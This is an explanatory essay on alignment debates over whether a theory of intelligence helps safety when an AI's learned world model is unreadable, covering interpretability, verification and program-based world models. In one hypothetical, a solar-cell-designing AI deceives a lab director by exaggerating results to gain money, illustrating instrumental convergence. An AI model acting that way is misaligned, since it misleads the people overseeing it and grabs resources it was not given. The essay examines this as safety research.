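# Does Understanding How Intelligence Works Help Alignment If the World Model Stays a Black Box?

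## What would it mean to understand intelligence but not the world model?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is difficult partly because a modern AI system learns most of what it knows. People write a program that learns, run it on a great deal of data, and end up with numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers disagree about how much of this learned knowledge they would have to interpret to make the system safe. Some think they could leave it uninterpreted if they understood the rest of the system: how it learns, plans, and combines old knowledge to deal with something new.

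Johannes C. Mayer, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, put this view forward in a short post in late 2024, and in the same words as a project in *AI Safety Camp 10*, the project list of a three-month online research programme. Today's developers set up a neural network and train it with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. Mayer wants people to design the algorithms of intelligence themselves. Those algorithms would stay constant, and only the *world model* would change, which is the part that stores what the system has learned about the world and predicts what will happen. Mayer expects such a system to be easier to reason about because it could not rewrite its own way of thinking. He would then use it for one narrow task with very large consequences, such as uploading a human, which means running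 a person's mind on a computer. On his forum page, Mayer describes the aim as a system capable enough to stop anyone from building misaligned AIs, and one that people understand well enough to be sure it would not kill them.

Mayer would also like the world model to be readable, but his case does not depend on it. In *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*, he argues that an unreadable world model does not matter if people can guarantee certain properties by changing the code that generates it. The world model could then be a *black box*, a component whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose contents they cannot read. Nobody has built such a system. In *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, Mayer's team of three summed up its work as conceptual and theoretical progress on modelling simple computable environments. The dispute is therefore about how useful a theory would be if somebody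 had one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain and is a research fellow at Astera, thinks that understanding intelligence but not the world model would do little for safety. He thinks the hard problems lie in what the system has learned and in the goals that people define in terms of that knowledge. The difference between advising and manipulating a person is extremely important for alignment, and he sees no way to secure it by working out whether the system stores its knowledge as links in a graph or in some other format. He compares this to someone who does not understand string theory and hopes that understanding it would reveal how to build a perpetual motion machine, which very general principles already rule out. Byrnes believes that equally general obstacles stand between a theory of intelligence and an AI that will not manipulate people.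 The analogy illustrates his conclusion but gives it little support, since alignment has no law as well established as the conservation of energy. He also thinks the search for such a theory is dangerous because it is *capabilities research*, work that makes AI systems more capable whatever its effect on safety.

### What counts as understanding

People can have full access to a system without understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network consists of millions of weights, the adjustable numbers that hold its knowledge. Researchers understand the code and can inspect every weight and intermediate result, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding has so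 far required a compact description, which lets people vary the idea and apply it to new problems.

The two researchers divide the image classifier AlexNet and the Go-playing program AlphaGo in this way. They count as compact the architecture (how the network's units connect), the loss function (a formula for the size of an error), the learning rule and the method of search or optimisation, which all fit into a few equations and recipes. The training data, which supply nearly all of the weights' content, can't be written that compactly. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the same style of explanation in the study of vision, where scientists state the architecture, the objective and the learning algorithm, and treat the particular computations as emerging from them.

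Mayer's project belongs to this family, but he wants more than the existing recipes provide. He wants to know how a system could discover for itself that "grab object" is a useful high-level action and "tree" a useful concept. In this dispute, a *theory of intelligence* is an account of how learning, planning and concept formation work in general, regardless of what a particular system has learned.

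Intelligence may not be a definite thing that can be found. Kaarel, another writer on the forum, compares the hope for a definitive understanding of problem-solving to the hope of "solving" mathematics, and argues in *4 general intelligence is not that definite* that limiting the question to the intelligence of actual humans does not help much, because that is already very rich. This is an objection to a finished theory, but it does not rule out a partial one, which might still be enough to design a particular system by hand.

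### The parts of a system

When Mayer said that he wanted a world-modelling program with no unlabelled parameters, even if the world model it built had many, Byrnes replied that ordinary machine learning already works this way. An *unlabelled parameter* is a learned number or symbol with no human-readable statement of what it stands for. Byrnes describes a store of knowledge, which he calls an *information repository*, a *learning algorithm* that changes the store in response to data, and an *inference algorithm* that uses the store to produce a prediction or an action. People write both algorithms in code they can read, and they also define the store's form, which fixes its possible states. Only the store's contents are learned, so all the unlabelled parameters are there.

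His example is the pretraining of a language model, the stage in which the model learns from a large body of text by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The store is the weights of a transformer, the standard network design for this purpose. Call all the weights together θ. The inference algorithm is the forward pass: the program sends the text so far through the layers of the network and gets out a probability for every possible next token. The program then looks up which token actually came next and computes the loss

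ℓ(θ) = −log p_θ(next token | text so far),

which is close to zero if the model gave that token a probability near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Backpropagation, which Byrnes names as the learning algorithm, goes back through the layers and calculates the gradient ∇ℓ(θ), that is, how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The weights then take a small step downhill,

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ),

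where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. A person chose everything in these two lines and can explain it, apart from the values in θ.

The store could be a web of symbols joined by rules instead of a list of weights, which looks more like logic and so more like something a person might follow. Byrnes's example of what a learner would put there is "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The grammar of this entry is clear, but a reader can't tell what it is about. The two entities might be tyres and blackness, or a debt and a threat. Mayer answered that a system with such entries would already be a lot of progress, because researchers do not even understand the internal structure of neural networks. He has a point about the format, but a readable format does not reveal what the entry means. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability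 was always inevitable, right?*, later argued that any program has to learn such facts if nobody types them in by hand, and so fills up with entries of this kind.

A system that acts also has a *planner* and a *value function*. The planner searches over possible actions and uses the world model to predict their results, and the value function scores each predicted result. If M_θ(s, a) is the world model's prediction of what follows from action a in situation s, and V is the value function, the planner looks for the action with the highest V(M_θ(s, a)). In practice, it compares long sequences of actions and cannot try them all.

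People can write V themselves or let the system learn it, and AlphaGo is one example that combines the two. *Limits to Legibility* describes its tree search as naturally readable, since the "argument" for a move is a sequence of board positions that anyone can replay. The network's judgement of how promising a position is is closer to a feeling, based on a huge number of past games. People wrote the planner and the rule for deciding who has won, but AlphaGo learned how to judge positions, and much of its strength depends on that judgement.

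Nobody wrote a planner into a language model, so any planning it does must happen in the weights. Another team in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on a set of programming problems. The team asked whether the model settles on a later token in advance and works towards it or improvises one token at a time, a question that reading the code for the forward pass would not have answered. The team found both, with frequent improvisation even on tasks where earlier studies had reported planning in other models.

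| Part | What it does | Where it comes from | In language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Changes the store in response to data | People write it | Backpropagation and a small step down the gradient |
| Inference algorithm | Uses the store to produce a prediction or an action | People write it | The forward pass |
| Form of the store | Fixes which contents are possible | People write it | The transformer architecture |
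| Contents of the store | Hold what the system has learned | Learning | The values of the weights |
| Planner | Searches over actions, using the world model to predict results | People write it in AlphaGo and would in Mayer's design | No separate part |
| Value function | Scores predicted results | Either people or learning | No separate part |

Mayer's condition that only the world model changes requires more than keeping the written algorithms fixed. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, describes two ways a language model learns. During training, a fairly simple written procedure does the learning. Once the model is in use, it also picks up patterns from the text in front of it, and the trained model itself, a highly complicated object, does this learning. The written algorithms have not changed, but a second way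 of learning has formed inside the world model. Fixed algorithms give Mayer what he wants only if the world model holds knowledge for them to use and does not come to hold procedures that do the thinking in their place.

The same worry applies to goals. A network may do well in training because it pursues the goal its designers trained it on, or because it pursues another goal that happened to produce equally good results. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. Someone who knows the loss function exactly may still not know which goal the system has.

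### A system that designs solar cells

A hypothetical case from the exchange between Mayer and Byrnes illustrates their disagreement. People build a system to Mayer's plan and ask it to design a better solar cell. They have written the learning algorithm, the inference algorithm and the planner. The system has learned about semiconductors, and also about laboratories and the people who run them, because they are part of how solar cells get made. The value function scores a plan by the fraction of sunlight the resulting cell would turn into electricity.

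The planner compares plans. One is to simulate a thousand coatings and have the laboratory test the best ten. Another is to obtain more money and laboratory time first, then have the laboratory test five hundred. The second plan gets the higher score because it will probably lead to a better cell. But the planner needs a way to obtain the money, and the world model may correctly predict that the laboratory's director will release it if the system exaggerates its early results. The system could then deceive the director without anyone having given it a wish to deceive. Byrnes uses this case to explain *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as gaining resources. He says the tendency exists because those means really are useful.

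Every part of the system worked correctly. The world model predicted well, the planner found the highest-scoring plan, and the value function measured what people designed it to measure. Someone who had read all the code would know in advance that the system would choose the highest-scoring plan it could find, but not whether that plan would include lying to the director. That depends on the contents of the world model, which nobody can read, and on the value function, which counts electricity but not honesty.

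Mayer thinks people can use their knowledge of the code to constrain the system. For instance, they might limit how far the planner searches, or find the smallest set of concepts the task needs and restrict the system to those. Designing a solar cell requires concepts about crystals and light, but perhaps none about human psychology. Byrnes thinks the task itself makes such measures ineffective, because the best way to get a better solar cell involves working with people.

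### What "useful for alignment" can mean

Byrnes noticed that he and Mayer meant different things by "very useful for alignment." He agrees that a theory of intelligence would clearly be useful for technical alignment research. But he does not think it would raise the odds of ending up with an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. To illustrate the difference, he imagines posting the source code of a misaligned superintelligence on a public website. Alignment researchers would have a great deal to study, but everyone would be doomed.

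Mayer also discusses at length the claim that understanding the algorithms would yield *guarantees* about the system. A guarantee here is a statement that holds for every store of knowledge the learning algorithm could produce from any data. If people can show that every possible θ has some property, they don't need to inspect the θ they got to know that it has that property. Programmers reason this way all the time. For example, they know that a loop that runs ten times will stop whatever numbers go in, as long as the step it repeats always finishes. This kind of reasoning is the main reason to think that a black-box world model might be tolerable.

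A guarantee about an AI system can hold and still rule out only one kind of failure. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests that an AI with a tightly bounded probability distribution could not fall for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. That protection would keep a solar-cell system from being swindled this way, but it would not make the laboratory's director any safer from the system. The commenter says that understanding a system well often just means knowing how it will kill you, and that "safe" implies blocking every failure mode.

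Mayer and Byrnes more or less agree that a theory would help researchers think. Mayer reports that his project has given him concepts that make a couple of approaches to alignment seem obvious, when they would not have seemed so before. This is his own impression of his progress, and it is hard for anyone else to check. Byrnes doubts that researchers need the theory to do this thinking. He argues that they can assume some familiar kind of world model, such as a Bayes net (a graph of variables joined by probabilities), and start on the alignment problem at once.

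Mayer and Byrnes disagree about guarantees. Mayer holds that people who understand the world-modelling program could ensure that the world models it builds have certain properties, such as containing no dangerous minds, though he says he does not know which property would rule such minds out. Byrnes accepts that designers will be able to make any system less capable, but he considers this obvious and of little use. He expects no guarantees about the things that matter, such as the difference between advice and manipulation.

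They disagree most about the odds of a good outcome. According to the proposal, solving intelligence would likely save the world. Mayer is more guarded in the comments, saying that understanding intelligence would not automatically solve alignment but would make it a lot more tractable. Mayer adds that anyone who found the algorithm before knowing how to steer it should keep it secret and ideally not run it. Byrnes thinks the search would more likely make things worse. Wyeth's view falls somewhere in between. He suspects that a short algorithm for intelligence exists, but that after enough learning and self-modification it would look like noise, so its original elegance might not make it safer. Yet he also expects deeper understanding to lead to safer algorithms, because it would let designers choose more wisely what the system optimises.

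## Must the world model of a capable system be unreadable?

If people could build a capable system with a readable world model, they would have little reason to accept a black box. Byrnes doubts that they can build one. In a comment under *Glass box learners want to be black box*, he considers the hope for a clean, elegant AI program and asks whether its source code would state that tyres are usually black.

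If the system's source code states the colour of tyres, programmers must have typed that in, along with every other such fact a capable system needs. Byrnes calls this unrealistic, and adds that even if they managed it, the code would be horribly complicated because the world is complicated. If the source code doesn't state the colour of tyres, it must contain a learning algorithm that works it out. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but a simple, legible algorithm also produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which nobody can read.

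Byrnes argues convincingly that a capable system has to learn most of what it knows. But the system might record its discoveries in a form that people can follow, so the learned part need not be unreadable. This requires something to attach the right labels to the discoveries.

### Where the labels come from

Some researchers expect systems based on logic or probability to be easier to read than neural networks. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues against this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small Bayes net. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. In symbols, the model is

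P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) P(B | A) P(C | A) P(D | B, C) P(E | D).

Nothing in this formula refers to rain. With other labels and other numbers, the same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect someone's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. A computer doesn't use the labels when it runs the model, so replacing them all with random strings wouldn't change any prediction.

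Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a system's internal symbols to things in the world. On this view, checking whether a node tracks trees is as hard as checking whether a neuron does, and naming the node "tree" may mislead people into thinking they have already checked. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because it is at least obvious that nobody knows what its parts mean.

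A reply under the post accepts the point but objects to the title. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to interpret. Someone who knows which five quantities it covers has only 120 ways to match names to nodes, and can test them against data. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller model may still be more readable in some literal sense, but nobody can read either. The commenter expects probabilistic models to grow from a handful of parameters that people understand today to billions of unlabelled nodes.

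A large model can still be readable, though. The Unity game engine models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz models how epidemics spread across the world. All three are large, but people can read them because programmers named the parts as they wrote them. The programmers also understood the physics or epidemiology beforehand, so these simulators are weak evidence about what a learner would produce.

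### A proof that powerful predictors must be long

A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) might seem to rule out a readable model. Legg asked whether a short program could learn to predict every fairly simple sequence. A sequence is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor p is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

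The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts:

x₁ = 1 − p(no bits yet), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

For example, take a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the predictor gets every bit wrong, although the pattern is simple. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. If those instructions take c bits, then K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p.

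Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn the sequence that contradicts it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Putting the two facts together gives

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Guessing at random does not remove this requirement, because we can still construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

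The theorem is about length, and a long program may still be readable. Legg's own construction is an example. He shows that a predictor of roughly n bits, plus a small correction, is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough output, where h is the number that would produce bits forever. It then finds one whose output matches the bits seen so far and copies its next bit. These instructions fit in a paragraph, and nearly all the predictor's length goes into writing out h, a single number with a clear meaning. Nobody could build this predictor in practice, because there is no general method for calculating h, but it is as long as the theorem requires and a person can understand every part of it.

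The theorem may not even require a predictor of our world to be long. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. The sequences that force a predictor to be long are practically impossible to compute. But the short predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, a total of about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. A real system has to be short enough to store and fast enough to use, so it will probably need a great deal of stored knowledge, and the theorem does not show whether people could read that knowledge.

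Legg also proves that above some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system, no particular predictor can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one and print the predictor it was about. The predictor would then have a short description, which the first theorem forbids. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. No theory of intelligence could therefore yield a proof that a system can learn nearly everything, but Legg's result does not rule out a proof that the system will never take some particular action, which is closer to what Mayer wants.

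### Why a short learner might grow into noise

Wyeth gives Legg's theorem as one of several reasons to expect a short learning algorithm to turn into something unreadable. He also points to transformers, where this has already happened. Another reason is Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because there is always a faster one. A commenter explains that the faster programs replace a long calculation with a table of stored answers. Someone reading such a program would find the answers but not the reasoning behind them.

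The most important argument here is about compression. If a file still contains a pattern, a better compressor can use it to shorten the file. A file that nobody can shorten further therefore looks like random noise. Wyeth thinks of understanding as a kind of compression, so he pictures deep knowledge as noise that the right machine can run. He labels the essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support, which seems fair. The argument describes a limit that no real system has to reach. Most of what makes a program readable, such as descriptive names, comments and steps that the author could have merged, is waste if the goal is compression. Designers could keep that waste and accept a larger, slower system.

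### Compressing the world into a readable language

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, draws nearly the opposite lesson from compression. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he proposes to build a powerful world model with no agent attached, in a symbolic language that people can read. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard but something people know how to do. They could then search the model for knowledge such as how to upload a mind or interpret neural networks.

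Ruthenis starts from how people understand complicated things. A biologist, for example, understands the body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells. Each step is simple enough to hold in mind once the earlier ones are understood. He infers that the world itself is organised into levels like these, an idea he takes from research on natural abstractions. A good compressor would use this structure to save space, storing what many cells have in common only once, at the level of the tissue. So a sufficiently powerful compressor, given enough varied data, should produce a well-organised world model.

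That model could still be in a language that nobody understands. Ruthenis's remedy is to measure length in a language that people do understand, such as Python. Out of all the Python programs that reproduce the data D, the process looks for the shortest:

minimise |q| over all programs q such that running q prints D.

If Python is a poor language for describing the world, the shortest program may define a better one and then use it. Ruthenis expects the program to build that language from Python in small, understandable steps, because that would take the least code. He thinks the search would avoid neural networks, since each weight is a separate number that adds to the length.

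The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is open to doubt. Any language can run inside Python once somebody has written an interpreter for it, and the interpreter has a fixed length however much data there is. If D is large enough, the search could return a program that contains an interpreter for a completely alien language, with everything else written in that language. Measuring length in Python would then do little to keep the model readable. A Python program can also contain a very long number, as Legg's predictor does, and still count as Python. Ruthenis is right that billions of weights add a lot of length, but that rules them out only if a tidier description of the same facts is shorter. Whether such a description exists is the question at issue, and he says that his conclusion depends on the world having the structure he describes. He also expects some "code-golfing",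 which means making code as short as possible at the expense of clarity.

Ruthenis's main evidence is that human world models are readable to the humans who have them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people can use their own concepts but often can't say how they recognise a face, and nobody can read another person's concepts from their brain. Ruthenis grants that parts of a human world model may be accessible only to intuition, and he would settle for a machine's world model that people understand as well as they understand their own.

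Another objection, raised in the comments under the agenda, is that a good world model needs an agent behind it. The commenter argues that a system could learn endlessly about the wrinkles in shirts, including whether they depend on what the sheep ate, and that only a system with goals has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replies that people can choose the data. He adds that a world model need not hold every concept in advance, since anybody can imagine a triangular light bulb on request without having stored one. If an invention requires goals, he says, the human operator can supply them. This works best when the operators already know roughly what to look for.

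Another commenter, who works on program induction (finding a program that explains given examples), said the plan needed a major revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that a problem that looks impossible with one set of tools can be manageable with another. Before the car, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. The commenter was not persuaded, because researchers in the field already use neural networks and hierarchical concepts, and Ruthenis had not said which new tools would replace theirs. The objection seems sound. Ruthenis splits the work into three problems, one of which is cutting raw data into pieces that a learner can compare. In 2025 he called that problem basically untouched, but he still thought three to five years might be enough.

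A third commenter cites Legg's theorem to argue that a more capable model must be more complicated. Ruthenis agrees but denies that the complexity makes the model unreadable. Wikipedia is too large for anyone to keep in mind, but people still use it because they can go straight to the page they need. This example answers the argument from complexity but not Byrnes's argument, because Wikipedia's writers tried to make it readable and gave every page a title.

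Ruthenis accepts that his work could be dangerous. Others could attach a better world model to a system that acts, so he would share the key algorithms only with people he trusts. The model might also come to simulate dangerous agents, which he counts among the main ways the plan could fail.

A 2024 proposal called constructability would have language models write AI systems directly as ordinary code, while people and automatic tests check each change. Its proponents point to the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020 and gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length. But chess has a few exact rules, and recognizing pictures is harder. A prototype that combined small networks for the parts of a flower told flowers from other images with 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for a single network of similar size. The plan would also need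 a powerful AI to write the code, and people can't read that AI.

### World models that language models write as programs

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) later tested a more limited version of this idea, in which a language model writes only the world model as a program. The tests used small grid worlds, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent acts for a while and records what happens. GPT-4 then writes Python code that predicts the next state and the reward. If the code gets any recorded step wrong, GPT-4 uses the failures to revise it. Some programs were more than 150 lines long. The agent learned from much less experience than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which took over a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes.

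Tang and colleagues say that people can inspect what the agent has learned, which is true for these puzzles. But nothing in their worlds is hidden or random, and every object comes with a name and a position. A door, for example, is labeled "door" and marked as locked or unlocked. The program is readable partly because the designers had already supplied the labels, as Wentworth would expect.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, moved on to two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another how fast the player moves left on a platform. The system combines their predictions as

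p(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ,

where pᵢ is the prediction of the ith program and θᵢ is the weight it gets. Programs that do little to explain the data end up with low weights, and the system deletes them.

For Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines of code from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames. WorldCoder's method produced fewer than 100 lines for the same game, and its model wrongly let the player fly and predicted bullets that do not exist. A planner scored 100 points with PoE-World's model and none with WorldCoder's. A standard reinforcement learning method also scored none after 20 million steps. In Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, PoE-World reached about −12, compared with −17 for WorldCoder and +17 for reinforcement learning after the full 20 million steps.

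Each rule in PoE-World is easy to read, but the model uses a lot of code for Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s game of rooms and ladders, and is still inaccurate. On random frames from the game, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time. It also can't work from the screen image, so it relies on an object detector, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to fix by hand for each game.

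By 2026, systems could do without such help. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come with no instructions and show the player only a grid of coloured squares. A system is scored on how far it gets and how many actions it takes, compared with people playing for the first time. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a Python model of each game, tested it against everything seen so far, and kept simplifying it. The system completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

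*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 99.2% on the same games with Claude Fable 5, which scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding tool. In Schema, the language model decides for itself what the objects are and writes a program of rules for how they behave. The program passes a check if its predictions match every observation when the whole history is replayed. Before each real move, the system predicts the result, and it abandons the plan as soon as a prediction fails.

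A test in MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, shows how such a program grows. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines of code, while a version of the agent that kept prose notes had 6,133 lines of them. At around action 2,600, the agent had worked out that a player on ice slides until something stops it. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-move route in a new room, and every move went as predicted. This is a good result for Ruthenis because each line of code came to account for more of the recorded events while the program's predictions stayed accurate, and people could read the rules it reused.

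In this setup, the language model supplies the labels instead of people. The check compares predictions with observations, so it does not test the labels. The program would still pass if somebody replaced every name with a random string or swapped "key" and "door" throughout. In a game, a person can notice wrong labels by watching the screen. That would be much harder for a program about chemistry or office politics that mentioned things its reader had never heard of.

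The readable program may also matter less as language models improve. It still helped Claude Opus 4.8, whose score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when Zeng and colleagues made it keep its model of the game in prose. But *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) found a smaller and less consistent advantage for programs. GPT-5.5 agents that kept notes in words did better than those that had to maintain a program with no further checks. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the note-taking agent completed every public level using 41% fewer actions than people needed. It could still write short scripts, so this was not a test of thinking without code. Full checking still gave the best scores, at a considerably higher cost. Developers who care only about performance may therefore have less and less reason to insist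 on a complete, readable model.

In all these experiments, an unreadable system writes the readable program. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the language model's prior knowledge of how the world might work. The program they can read models only one puzzle. The knowledge that helped GPT-4 guess what a door does is still in its unreadable weights, as is other everyday knowledge, such as the colour of tyres.

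The method also works only where a person or a language model can write the rules down. Within that range it can be very accurate. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports programs that stay exact over 20 steps while a language model and a small neural network accumulate errors, but it leaves worlds made of raw pixels to learned models. *Code World Model* (2026) likewise uses code for the rules of a visual world and a learned video model for its appearance. That may be acceptable for a game, where the appearance rarely matters to the plan. But in the solar-cell case, the dangerous knowledge is about how the laboratory's director will react, and nobody has written rules for that.

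### Guarantees that need a readable model

One approach to AI safety depends directly on getting a world model that people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that describes what must or must not happen, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. Such a guarantee might take the form

P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε,

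where M is the world model and ε is a small number.

The subscript matters because the guarantee covers only what happens in M. If M leaves out the laboratory's director, the verifier can certify a plan that involves lying to the director. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore requires M to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where possible to allow for more than could happen, so that it errs on the safe side. M can leave out everything else. Somebody has to judge whether M covers enough, and they have very little to judge by if M is a black box. Testing M's predictions would help with ordinary situations, but a capable planner may look for unusual ones.

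A compromise is to keep a learned model for prediction and build a simpler symbolic model beside it for the verifier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for this, and points to work that measures how much such an abstraction differs from the learned model. People would then have to read only the symbolic model, but they would still need assurance that the difference stays small in situations the learner has not encountered.

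The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has changed the direction of its *Safeguarded AI* programme, the largest public effort of this kind. One group of researchers in the programme set out to create a language and platform for formal world models, specifications and proof certificates. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped the selection process for the programme's second technical area. It also widened the work on tools, which had focused on computer control of physical systems, to include the verification of software and hardware.

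ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products. ARIA says the programme will demonstrate the toolkit in cybersecurity. The new targets, software and chips, are much easier to model than a laboratory and its staff. Software is already formal text, and engineers describe chips in formal languages before anyone makes them, so a verifier can start from a description that people wrote.

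## If the learning code is already readable, what is left to understand?

Byrnes pointed out that people can already read the code that trains and runs a language model, so everything unreadable is in the weights. But weights can hold methods for working things out as well as facts such as the colour of tyres, and the training code may give no hint of what those methods are.

### How a small network learned to add

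In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered one such method from a very small transformer. The network's task was addition modulo 113: add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. A programmer would write this as (a + b) % 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing.

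The network used trigonometry. It placed each number at an angle on a circle, added the angles, and found the answer at the resulting angle. On a clock with five hours, for example, each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Together they make 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, the position of 2. This is correct, since 3 + 4 = 7 leaves 2 after subtracting 5.

The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, and combines them with a school identity:

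cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w = 2πk/P, P is the number of hours and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each hour goes. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. For 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock with k = 1, the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

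With 113 hours, one circle separates the answers poorly. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on each circle. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn almost complete the circle. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

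The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with only these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the error on the test questions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

Nothing in the training code mentions circles. It does include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and without it the network never got beyond memorising its training questions. Someone who knew this might have expected an economical method, but would still have had to discover which one. Other training settings matter too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for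 the same sum. However, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) found the circle method in a very different kind of network. Theory explained the result only after people had taken a network apart, when mathematicians proved that the circle method maximises the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one's.

Testing the network's answers would also have given a misleading picture of its training. The network soon got all its training questions right while failing most of the others, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The rise looked sudden in the test results, but the circle method had been growing gradually in the weights, and accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

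Mayer used this network to dispute Wentworth's claim that deep learning is no less interpretable than logic or probability. He said the circle method, written in Python, would be harder to understand than the obvious one-line program. Byrnes answered that the comparison is unrepresentative because the one-line program has no unlabelled parameters, whereas any artificial general intelligence would need some to do a real-world task. He suggested comparing an image classifier that has 100 million weights with 5 million lines of Python that contain a million nonsense variable names. He thought the Python would be only slightly less inscrutable.

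The example shows that people can learn something useful about a network without labelling its facts, though Byrnes is right about scale and a sum is a poor stand-in for a model of the world. A commenter under Wentworth's post suggested finding the part of a network that performs a Fourier transform and replacing it with a call to a standard library, as a programmer might when reviewing code. Mayer hopes to design such procedures in advance so that nobody has to find them inside a network.

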